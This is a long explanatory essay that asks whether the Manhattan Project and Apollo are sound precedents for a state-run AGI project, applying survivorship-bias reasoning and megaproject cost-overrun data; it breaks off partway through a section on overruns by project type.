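# The Manhattan Project and Apollo as Models for AI: Survivorship Bias and the Record of State Megaprojects

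## Calls for a national or international AI project, and the argument from famous successes

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program in which the United States built the atomic bomb. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, and American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Japan in August 1945. Apollo was NASA's program to land a person on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, a deadline President Kennedy set in May 1961. The first landing came in July 1969. Both were megaprojects, which are very large, complex projects that usually cost at least a billion US dollars and take many years. Both were also crash programs, in which a state spends far more than it normally would to reach one technical goal quickly. The two terms only partly overlap. A long rail tunnel, for example, is a megaproject, but governments seldom build one as an emergency.

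People who want governments to take charge of building advanced artificial intelligence often cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Their goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. One state would lead or control a national AGI project, while several states would own or govern an international one together. Whether the two programs are good evidence of how such a project would fare depends on what happened to the other programs that people could have cited but did not.

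### What the proposals ask for

The bluntest request came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on the security side of economic relations with China. The top recommendation in the Commission's November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. As specific steps toward this, the Commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies and fund those contracts. It also recommended that the Secretary of Defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority in defense procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

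In 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright took up the comparison, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department runs the national laboratories that grew out of the original project, and it offered land on its own sites, including Oak Ridge, to companies that would build data centers there. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) noted that the department had repeatedly drawn the parallel and had indicated that it would use its powers to help. Private companies would still build the models, while Wright offered them power and land.

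The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, which President Trump signed on November 24, 2025, describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents. The government's page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the Mission as a science initiative that unites 15 federal agencies with industry, academia and the national laboratories. The department made its first awards in July 2026. The Mission aims for faster science, not AGI, and its parallel with the bomb is loose because the Manhattan Project had a single product while the Mission has a list of scientific challenges. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall,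 argues that Trump should direct the Mission to cure cancer before his term ends. The columnist considers this "very doable", partly because AI developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing to the Mission, a figure that comes from the columnist and not the department.

European proposals instead invoke CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund and govern. The phrase "CERN for AI" has had several meanings. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, used the idea in 2017 to call for a large public research effort with open results. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers that started in 2018, wanted a central facility with shared computing. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centers and called the partnership behind it "akin to a CERN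 for AI". Most of these plans would give scientists and firms shared computers, a much smaller step than a jointly owned program to build AGI.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that a group of mostly Western states formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and so decide ordinary questions alone, while the other founders would hold 15 percent between them. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into the models or whether to release their weights (the learned numbers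 that make up a model), would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

Members would ban the most advanced training runs outside the project. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and pay for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Half of its data centers would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding member would hold a kill switch. MacAskill's reasons have more to do with control than with speed. He wants a monopoly, at least for a while, so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments, and he wants no single country to control the result. He calls the plan work in progress on a line of research he does not expect to pursue, and he thinks the specifics are almost certainly off.

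### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is not a national AGI project, though its name comes closer to suggesting one than that of any other American body. The name doesn't describe what the systems can do, because an order of September 29 had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

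Trump did not say what powers the force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day. Later reports suggest a committee that supervises and advises. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day window that ends around February 12, 2027. At that meeting, its members agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and they discussed no new laws or rules. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes to examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. Clayton said on October 17 that Americans want the government to be the "cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI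 Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force will not work as an AI research laboratory.

By December the force had moved on to the voluntary accord that Trump had signed with leaders of AI companies in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates agreed on December 3: an external auditor for each company by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. None of these accounts mentions a budget for the force. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. More important for a comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, it has no technical goal, such as reaching AGI by a set date, against which to judge its progress.

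### Who objects, and why

The best-known reply to the Commission came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes rivals would let one state gain a permanent advantage over them. They think China would be more likely to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and want the United States to rely on it instead of racing for a monopoly.

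Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). A state would race to build superintelligent AI only if it believed that the technology confers a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this belief is right, the race also risks war between great powers, loss of control over the systems, and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so the reason for racing is equally a reason not to race.

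These objections mostly accept the forecast that a project would succeed. A rival has no reason to sabotage a program it expects to fail, and a project that never delivers AGI concentrates little power. MacAskill raises doubts about competence more directly when he lists the drawbacks of his own proposal. He says an international project would be more bureaucratic, so it could fall behind its competitors or handle a dangerous system badly. The success rate of such programs therefore matters to both supporters and opponents of a project.

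### Four uses of a precedent

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI can use the comparison for at least four purposes, and the objection from survivorship bias is stronger against some than others. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by its successes because the failures are out of sight or go unmentioned.

One purpose of citing the Manhattan Project and Apollo is to predict success. In May 2025 the Department of Energy posted that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that the United States would win. President Nixon made the same inference in his State of the Union address of January 1971, when he asked Congress to direct at cancer the same concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken man to the Moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December. Treatment has improved a great deal since, but cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the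 United States. The two successes Nixon cited were a poor guide to how his own program would turn out.

A second purpose is to justify a scale of spending, and Berg and Ho provide an example. They calculate that the Manhattan Project at its peak took 0.4 percent of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and that NASA at the peak of Apollo took about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Spending Apollo's share for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware and computing power per dollar rising 30 percent a year, would by their estimate pay for a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations over 100 days. A second estimate, based on the trend in sales of Nvidia's AI chips, gives about 3 × 10^29. They settle on 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

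That calculation does not depend on whether other crash programs worked. The country did once spend those shares of its income without going bankrupt. The comparison is even modest, because Berg and Ho put the coming annual cost of AI hardware in the United States at around $230 billion on existing trends. Much of the effect of a national project would therefore come from consolidation. They estimate that pooling the chips in one organization would bring progress in scale forward by about a year, even without other substantial help. They neither predict nor recommend such a project. Survivorship bias enters only if someone goes from "we could afford this" to "it would be worth the money", since the worth depends on the chance that the project works.

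People also use precedents as models for how to organize a project. MacAskill borrows Intelsat's weighted voting and small founding group. Trump drew a looser comparison in September 2026, when he likened a proposed "AI Force" to the Space Force, the military branch he had created in 2019. Graham (2026), in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*, reported that Trump offered few details about its mission or authority. Survivorship bias can mislead people who copy organizations in this way. Even if a forceful single director ran both the bomb project and Apollo, that is a reason to appoint one only if failed programs more often lacked such a director, and a person who has studied only the two successes cannot know whether they did.

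Finally, a precedent can rally support. The government's initiatives page opens by stating that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. Talk of races and Moon landings may raise money and attract engineers whether or not the cases are typical, but the audience may take it as a forecast that an AI project will succeed.

### The predictive argument, premise by premise

Advocates rarely set out the forecast in full. Written down, it comes to this:

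1. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both met their goals.
2. Their success shows what state crash programs tend to achieve.
3. An AI project would be like them in the ways that mattered to their success.
4. So an AI project would probably succeed.

Premise 1 is true in that the bomb exploded and the astronauts landed, though how closely either project kept to its planned cost and schedule is a separate question. Premise 3 is open to obvious challenges. For example, physicists in 1942 could use the theory of fission to estimate roughly what a bomb required, and nobody has a comparable theory of AGI.

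The word "probably" in the conclusion depends on premise 2. Without premise 2, the other premises show only that an AI project could succeed, which few people deny. Premise 2 is a claim about a base rate, here the share of all state crash programs that reach their goals. The evidence offered for it is two programs that people remember because they succeeded.

The argument still needs the missing cases if an advocate drops premise 2 and relies on premise 3 alone. The advocate could say that the average program's record doesn't matter, because we know why these two worked and will reproduce the causes. This is a respectable argument and perhaps the best one available, but it runs into the difficulty about the forceful director. Both programs had plenty of money, top priority for materials, a clear goal and a frightening rival. To find out which of these mattered, one has to look at programs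 that had them and failed.

### Wald's aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers saw where bullet holes clustered on bombers that returned from missions and proposed adding armor there. The mathematician Abraham Wald told them to armor the places without holes, because the planes hit in those places had not come back.

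Wald did work on the problem, at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, and the reasoning in the story is sound, but the scene with the officers is much less certain. His eight memoranda of 1943, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, contain technical derivations and no account of a confrontation. W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the group, recalled in 1980 that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, which is about the closest evidence for the scene. The familiar drawing of a bomber covered in red dots is a much later illustration and does not plot Wald's data.

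Wald's papers are more useful here than the legend, because they show what correcting for survivorship bias requires. In one example, 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Somebody who studied only the returning planes would count 102 hits and no losses, and might conclude that hits are harmless.

Wald assumes that no plane goes down without a hit and, in the simplest case, that each hit leaves a plane flying with the same probability q. A plane due to take j hits then gets home with probability q^j. If a_j is the share of all 400 planes that returned with j hits, the share that was due to take j hits must be a_j divided by q^j. Added up over every j from one upward, these shares must equal the share of planes that took any hits at all, which is everything except the 80 percent that came home untouched:

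0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit has about a 15 percent chance of bringing down a plane. Wald extends the method to parts of the aircraft and derives the point of the popular story algebraically. If a part takes up a quarter of the target area but has far fewer than a quarter of the holes on returning planes, hits there are especially deadly.

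The calculation works because Wald knew that 400 planes had taken off. He could count the 20 missing ones even though they left no evidence of where they had been hit. The equivalent for crash programs would be a list of every program a government started, including those it cancelled early, kept secret or quietly folded into something else. People who cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo do not usually supply such a list.

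### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that governments have run 40 crash programs and 8 reached their goals, a success rate of 20 percent. Suppose also that a writer looking for an example cites any given success with probability 0.5 and any given failure with probability 0.02. The expected number of citations is 8 × 0.5 = 4 for successes and 32 × 0.02 = 0.64 for failures, so successes make up 4 / 4.64, or about 86 percent, of the expected total. A reader who takes the cited cases as a fair sample will conclude that about 86 percent of crash programs succeed, when the actual rate in this example is 20 percent.

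The same result follows more simply from odds. The true odds of success are 8 to 32, or 0.25. The writer is 25 times as likely to cite a success as a failure, so the odds among cited cases are 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, which again makes 86 percent of them successes. The citation rates affect this share only through their ratio. If writers cited everything a tenth as often, at 0.05 and 0.002, fewer examples would appear in print, but the share of successes among them would not change.

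Correcting for the bias means dividing the cited odds by that ratio. Nobody has measured the ratio, and the corrected odds are very sensitive to it. Here is what a cited success share of 86 percent would imply under different assumed ratios.

| How many times likelier a success is to be cited than a failure | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 86% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 25 | 20% |
| 100 | 6% |

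By the same reasoning, two famous successes are weak evidence that crash programs usually succeed. Suppose the true success rate is either 20 percent or 80 percent. If two programs were drawn at random and both had succeeded, the evidence would favor the higher rate by 16 to 1, since the chance of two successes is 0.64 at the higher rate and 0.04 at the lower. But if a writer with the 25-to-1 preference for citing successes chose the two cases, and the citations are treated as independent, both would be successes about 98 percent of the time at the higher rate and still about 74 percent of the time at the lower. The evidence would then favor the higher rate by only about 1.3 to 1, so someone who began undecided should remain nearly undecided.

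This is a reason to set aside premise 2 as it stands, but it does not show that an AI project would fail. The fame of the two successes is as compatible with a high success rate among such projects as with a low one, so it is weak evidence either way. The Manhattan Project and Apollo still show that governments can sometimes succeed at this sort of project. An AI project might also belong to a subgroup of programs whose record is much better than the average.

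Critics who collect failures introduce the opposite selection bias. If 80 percent of crash programs succeeded, but critics were 25 times as likely to cite any given failure as any given success, only about 14 percent of their examples would be successes.

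## How the Manhattan Project and Apollo measured up to their own plans

Both programs reached the goals people remember them for. Fewer people know how well each kept to its budget and schedule, or how well it served its stated purpose.

Success can mean four things. A project reaches its technical goal if the thing it set out to make works. It is on time if that happens by the date its planners set. Its cost overrun is its actual cost compared with the cost estimated at a stated earlier date, adjusted for inflation. It delivers its promised benefits if the people who paid for it get what its sponsors said they would, and any gap is a benefit shortfall. A project can pass one test and fail another. For example, a new railway may open on time and on budget but carry half the passengers its planners forecast.

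Officials made several estimates of the time and cost of both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. How well each program did against its plans depends heavily on which estimate we use.

### What the Manhattan Project cost

The US Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices. The project cost roughly 15 times the original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944.

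*We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) uses a later estimate. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for President Roosevelt, guessed that an expanded project would cost $400 million. The final bill of about $2 billion was five times that. Bush's guess is the better baseline, because Roosevelt gave his final approval to build a bomb that same month and the earlier $148 million estimate covered only three of the project's five years. Neither multiple is adjusted for inflation, but American prices rose far too little during the war to explain a fivefold increase.

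Part of the Manhattan Project's overrun went toward guarding against technical failure. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of producing the bomb's fuel would work on a large scale, so the Army built plants for both uranium, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and plutonium, at Hanford in Washington State. According to Wellerstein, those two sites took around 80 percent of all the money, while Los Alamos, the project's best-known laboratory, took 4 percent. Both routes worked, so the government could have saved a great deal by choosing one, but in 1942 that choice would have carried a real chance of ending up with no bomb. The overrun is therefore connected to the technical success, and it would be wrong to treat it as simple mismanagement.

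Secrecy protected the Manhattan Project from the usual consequences of an overrun. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and Roosevelt paid for the early work from special funds he controlled. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman. In February 1944 the congressional leadership gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". By Wellerstein's account, officials eventually told a few politicians about the project so that they would approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet.

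At its peak in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what it was for. Unlike a program that depends on yearly appropriations, it never had to justify its rising cost in public. We therefore can't tell from its survival whether an openly funded project could go five times over its estimate and continue.

### A bomb meant for Germany

The $148 million estimate assumed the work would finish in 1944. The first test came in July 1945, so the project was late by that plan, though still very quick. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) takes the project's length as three and a half years and uses that as its measure of how fast a state could sprint toward AGI.

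The more important deadline was to build a bomb before Germany did. Scientists had pressed for an American bomb because they feared that Germany was building one, and Wellerstein describes the original purpose as deterrence. The fear turned out to be mistaken. German scientists explored the idea, but their government never committed the people or money that a production program needed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the American test.

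By then the project's purpose had changed. Officials had come to assume, mostly without debate, that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and their attention had moved from Germany to Japan. Some of the project's scientists at the University of Chicago tried to start a discussion about this, but the people in power never took their proposals seriously. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb.

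How to score the Manhattan Project's benefits is debatable. The test of benefits compares what a project delivered with what its sponsors expected, and they expected protection from a weapon that Germany was not building. There is still a good defense of the decision to start, because the fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942, and fire insurance is not a waste of money just because the house didn't burn down. People now credit the project with the surrender of Japan, but scholars still dispute how much the bombs contributed to it and whether it was right to use them on cities at all.

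The bomb also gave the United States a shorter lead than its officials expected. They believed there was a single atomic "secret" and that an American monopoly could last, but Soviet spies had penetrated the project deeply, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Wellerstein argues that haste and secrecy left the country with no coherent policy on atomic energy after the war. The secrecy kept Congress and the public uninformed, but Wellerstein thinks the Axis powers stayed ignorant largely because their intelligence services in the United States were weak.

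### Apollo's estimates and Webb's margin

Whether Apollo kept to its budget, as people often remember, depends on the estimate, because officials produced several very different ones within about six months.

Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager at the time, describes three early estimates of Apollo's cost in his memoir *Project Apollo* (2005), which NASA published. In December 1960 President Eisenhower's science adviser told the cabinet that a moon landing might cost $26 billion to $38 billion. In February 1961 a NASA group under the engineer George Low estimated $7 billion. Low's group greatly underestimated the cost of facilities and operations and left out much of what NASA would need, including Gemini, the two-man flights on which astronauts practiced for Apollo. In June a larger study under Bill Fleming divided the program into 1,200 tasks, estimated the cost of each and arrived at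 a total of $12 billion.

James Webb, whom Kennedy had made head of NASA that February, gave higher figures than his engineers. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, drawing on Piers Bizony's biography of Webb, reports that the first projection Webb saw was $10 billion. He objected that his staff were assuming everything would work every time, and they came back with $13 billion. Webb then told Congress that Apollo would cost upwards of $20 billion, and explained to his colleagues that he had put "an administrator's discount" on it. According to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, a history of the decision, he had already told Kennedy on April 14, 1961, that a landing would cost more than $20 billion, and Kennedy thought this too much and put off deciding.

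Apollo's final cost is also uncertain. The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, went back to NASA's budget documents for *How much did the Apollo program cost?* and counted $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Of this, $20.6 billion went directly on the project and $5.2 billion on ground facilities, salaries and overhead. The Congressional Research Service uses a NASA figure of $19.4 billion. Casey Dreier's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019) reports that NASA's own cost estimators once met to agree on a number and failed. The notes of their meeting describe the data as "extremely sketchy".

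The table compares the Planetary Society's $25.8 billion with each estimate. It doesn't correct for inflation, which would lower the multiples somewhat.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Estimate | Final cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | Eisenhower's science adviser | $26–38 billion | 0.7–1.0 |
| February 1961 | Low's group at NASA | $7 billion | 3.7 |
| April 1961 | Webb, to Kennedy | more than $20 billion | at most 1.3 |
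| June 1961 | Fleming's group at NASA | $12 billion | 2.2 |

Apollo cost up to 29 percent more than Webb's figure, or about 3 percent more if we count only direct costs. It cost more than twice the estimate in the most detailed study by NASA's engineers.

Individual parts of the program had ordinary cost overruns. By the spring of 1962, according to NASA, the contractor for the main spacecraft had raised its estimate substantially, and by May program offices expected to need $425 million more than the White House had requested for the next fiscal year. Congress had heard an early estimate of about $400 million for the main launch complex in Florida, and a NASA official later told a committee it would be $481,576,000, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. Webb's margin could absorb many such increases.

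A generous margin can be good forecasting, since Webb knew that things go wrong and his figure was much closer to the actual cost than his staff's. But it also makes cost a weaker measure of performance, because an administrator who doubles every estimate will seldom overrun, even if the project wastes money. To tell whether Apollo was well run or had a padded budget, we would need to know what the work should have cost, which nobody knew in 1961 because no one had done it before.

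### The fire and the deadline

Webb also put a margin on the date. A few days before Kennedy's speech to Congress in May 1961, Webb received a draft that promised a landing in 1967. According to the NASA memoir, he called the speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, and argued against committing the country to such a bold date. They settled on "within the decade".

The engineers were split on whether a 1967 landing was possible. In March NASA had told Kennedy that more money could bring the first landing forward from 1973 to 1970. Low's group thought 1968 or 1969 was achievable if spacecraft could meet and dock in orbit, and believed the program required no invention or breakthrough. Fleming's group considered 1967 feasible if funding came at once and there were no labor slowdowns or major catastrophes.

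In January 1967, a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test. The hatch opened inward, and Seamans recalls that the rising pressure held it shut with a force of four tons. President Johnson let NASA investigate itself, despite the risk that people would suspect a cover-up, and the review board delivered what Seamans calls hard-hitting findings in a little over two months. NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968.

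Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before the end of the decade. With the same budget and the same fire, the program would have missed the date in Kennedy's draft by about a year and a half. Apollo would then probably be known as a late project, even though the engineering would have been the same.

### What Apollo promised and what lasted

Kennedy told Congress that no other space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind, or more important for the long-range exploration of space" than a Moon landing. NASA's five goals for Apollo were to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home, establish technology for other national interests in space, achieve American preeminence in space, explore the Moon scientifically, and develop people's ability to work in the lunar environment.

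Apollo clearly impressed people, got the United States to the Moon before the Soviet Union, and did much lunar science. It did less well on its promise of long-range exploration. NASA had planned ten landings, up to Apollo 20, but canceled three of the flights in 1970. Six of the remaining seven attempts succeeded, and an explosion on the way to the Moon forced Apollo 13 to turn back. After the last landing, in December 1972, NASA stated in its budget proposal that the program had met its planned objectives and needed no more funding. The last Saturn V, the rocket that had carried the astronauts, flew in 1973. In March 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) still called Apollo the only successful program to land people on the Moon.

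Supporters also credit Apollo with large economic spillovers, but these are harder to check, and few people made them central to the case for the program in 1961.

Accounts disagree about how popular Apollo was at the time. The CERN physicist Giudice (2011) writes in *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* that public opinion was firmly behind Kennedy in 1961 and that Congress approved the plan almost unanimously, but he cites no poll. Wellerstein points out that many people at the time saw Apollo as extravagant Cold War propaganda in a country with serious troubles at home. Funding votes suggest that early enthusiasm in Congress soon weakened. In 1963 a House committee cut $474 million from NASA's $5.7 billion request, as Time's *Space Still Moonward Bound* reported, and nearly half of the cut fell on human spaceflight. Some critics wanted to explore with robotic probes, which cost far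 less.

### The emergencies that paid for them

Apollo took 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, the same share as the Manhattan Project, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its share of federal spending was 2.2 percent, compared with 1 percent for the Manhattan Project. Berg and Ho's figure of 0.8 percent of GDP is higher mainly because it covers all of NASA. In fiscal year 1966, Apollo received $3 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion.

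People had proposed both projects before the emergencies, but the government had been unwilling to pay for them. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Roosevelt about fission in 1939, but the committee he set up achieved little for several years. The work grew after encouraging calculations arrived from Britain, and Roosevelt gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

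Apollo's prospects changed faster. Eisenhower's cabinet heard the estimate of $26 billion to $38 billion in December 1960. In the NASA memoir, Seamans recalls that people sighed, and that everybody laughed when somebody said scientists who got the Moon would soon ask for the planets. On April 12, 1961, Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Kennedy still hesitated over Webb's price two days later. Within a week, a US-backed invasion of Cuba had failed at the Bay of Pigs, and Kennedy was asking Vice President Johnson for a space program with "dramatic results in which we could win". Low's study had made a landing look more practical than it had in December, but the costs had not fallen nearly enough to explain the change of mind.

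Webb worried that the sense of crisis would pass, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, and tried with little success to get the President and Congress to commit to the program for the long term. Instead, he told committees that even a small cut would lose the chance of landing within the decade. This argument worked long enough that most of the expensive development was over by the time support faded. Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and the Planetary Society's analysis credits this early funding with much of the program's success.

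### The verdict on each measure

| Measure | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Technical goal | Reached | Reached |
| Time | Later than the first estimate, which ended in 1944 | Met the public deadline; missed the 1967 date in Kennedy's draft |
| Cost | About five times the estimate at approval | Up to 29 percent over Webb's figure; more than twice the engineers' |
| Benefits | The German bomb it was meant to deter did not exist; the American monopoly lasted four years | Won the race and the prestige; the ability to land people on the Moon lapsed after 1972 |

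In the early 1960s, when rockets often blew up on or near the launch pad, NASA's project teams agreed to count a flight as a success only if it achieved all its stated objectives. By that rule, about 55 percent of missions succeeded in the early 1960s, rising to 80 percent by the middle of the decade. If we apply the same rule to whole programs and include the budget among the objectives, the Manhattan Project fails. Apollo passes only if we take Webb's figure as the budget, allow a moderate overrun and don't count a lasting presence on the Moon among the objectives.

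That standard may be too strict for an emergency. Roosevelt would very likely have approved the bomb at $2 billion if he had believed Germany was close to having one, and it would be odd to call the project a failure because Bush had underestimated the cost. Advocates of an AI project who want to win a race could say the same about their own budget, but their case would then rest on the benefits of finishing first. The Manhattan Project's record is least encouraging on that point, since Germany was not racing and the Soviet Union caught up within four years.

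## What the data show about the outcomes of large projects

Nobody has a complete list of crash programs, which would be the equivalent of Wald's count of the bombers that took off. The closest substitute is a database of large projects in general that Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has been building since the 1990s. Many claims that megaprojects nearly always go wrong trace back to it.

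### From 258 projects to 16,000

In the first sample of 258 transport projects that Flyvbjerg's team published in 2002, final costs ran 28 percent above the estimates on average. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Nine of ten estimates were too low, according to a New York Times summary quoted in Friedemann's blog review *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Flyvbjerg began the work because he couldn't find the figures he wanted, and his team needed five years to assemble the sample. He told Michael Barnard in the podcast interview *How Big Things Get Done* that people who finish a project almost never go back to compare the result with the plan.

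By 2021 the sample had grown to 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester 2021) sorts them into eight types: bridges, buildings, bus rapid transit, dams, power plants, rail, roads and tunnels. The 2023 book, which Flyvbjerg wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 projects of 25 types in 136 countries. The new types include IT systems, Olympic Games, mines, and aerospace and defense projects.

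The team uses every project for which it can find reliable records, including those that other researchers collected. For the 2021 paper it threw out roughly a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data, often because nobody could establish which year's prices a figure was in. The resulting collection is very large and well documented, but it is not a random sample of all projects.

### What counts as an overrun

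Flyvbjerg and Bester express an overrun as the ratio of actual to estimated cost, so 1.40 means 40 percent over. They use the estimate that decision-makers had when they decided to build. They took this rule from Don Pickrell, who studied American urban rail in 1990 and argued that later estimates are irrelevant because they could not have influenced the decision. Other researchers have disputed the group's choice of estimates, but under this rule, at least, revising the budget halfway through a project does not erase its overrun.

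Under this rule, the baselines would be Bush's guess for the Manhattan Project and Webb's figure for Apollo, since the engineers' detailed study came only after Kennedy's speech. The overruns would be about 400 percent for the Manhattan Project and at most 29 percent for Apollo, before adjusting for inflation.

Benefits are harder to measure. Flyvbjerg and Bester compare forecast and actual benefits in the first year of operation, using the planners' own unit, such as passengers or vehicles. They use the first year, even for railways that may run for a century, because data for later years rarely exist. Where such data do exist, they report, projects that start below forecast tend to stay there. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it carried 45 percent of the train passengers forecast for its opening year, and traffic still had not caught up with the forecast after twenty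 years.

### The results for public works

Average cost overruns for the eight project types in the 2021 sample ranged from 24 percent for roads to 85 percent for dams. On average, rail projects cost 40 percent more than planned and carried 34 percent fewer passengers than forecast in their first year.

Cost overruns and benefit shortfalls compound. Suppose a government approves a railway expecting benefits worth twice the cost. If costs then run over by the average 40 percent and benefits fall short by the average 34 percent, the ratio of benefits to costs drops from 2 to about 0.94 (2 × 0.66 / 1.40), and the railway is worth slightly less than it cost. Flyvbjerg and Bester find that forecasts overstate this ratio by 50 to 200 percent, depending on the type of project. In about four fifths of cases, higher benefits did not make up for higher costs.

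The evidence on benefits is weaker than the evidence on costs. Bus rapid transit had an even larger shortfall than rail, at 58 percent, but forecasts for bridges, buildings, power plants and roads were fairly accurate on average. Across the whole sample, benefits came to 94 percent of forecast, and Flyvbjerg and Bester concede that one could call this surprisingly good. Most project types also have few projects with benefit data. Only 327 of the 2,062 projects have data on both cost and benefit, although the main tests gave similar results on those 327 alone.

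The sample gives little evidence that planners have learned from past projects. Forecasts did not become less biased over the 86 years the sample covers, and the bias differed little from one part of the world to another.

### Nine in ten

The book's best-known figures are that 91.5 percent of projects go over budget, over schedule or both, and that 0.5 percent meet their budget, schedule and promised benefits. Flyvbjerg told Barnard that about 48 percent of projects come in on budget or better, so the first figure does not mean that nine in ten go over budget, as people often say. Only about 8 percent come in both on budget and on time, so some 40 percent keep to their budgets but finish late.

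The wrong version can be traced to an older Flyvbjerg article, the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, which states that nine out of ten megaprojects have cost overruns. That matches the 2002 result for transport. This claim and the figure from the later database can both be true, because the database contains many types of project, including small ones and some, such as solar farms, that rarely overrun by much.

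These headline figures also count a project as a miss whether it finishes a month or a decade late, so they don't measure how large the misses are. Calculating the 0.5 percent requires data on benefits, which most projects in the 2021 sample lacked, so that figure presumably rests on far fewer than 16,000 projects.

### Overruns by type of project

An appendix to the book lists the average overrun for each of the 25 types, and Friedemann quotes several of these averages. The figures below for hydroelectric dams, fossil-fuel plants, wind and transmission lines come from *How big energy projects get done*, a forum post that quotes a review. The average for IT comes from *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*, a blog post by Lin. These are weak sources, though they agree wherever they overlap.

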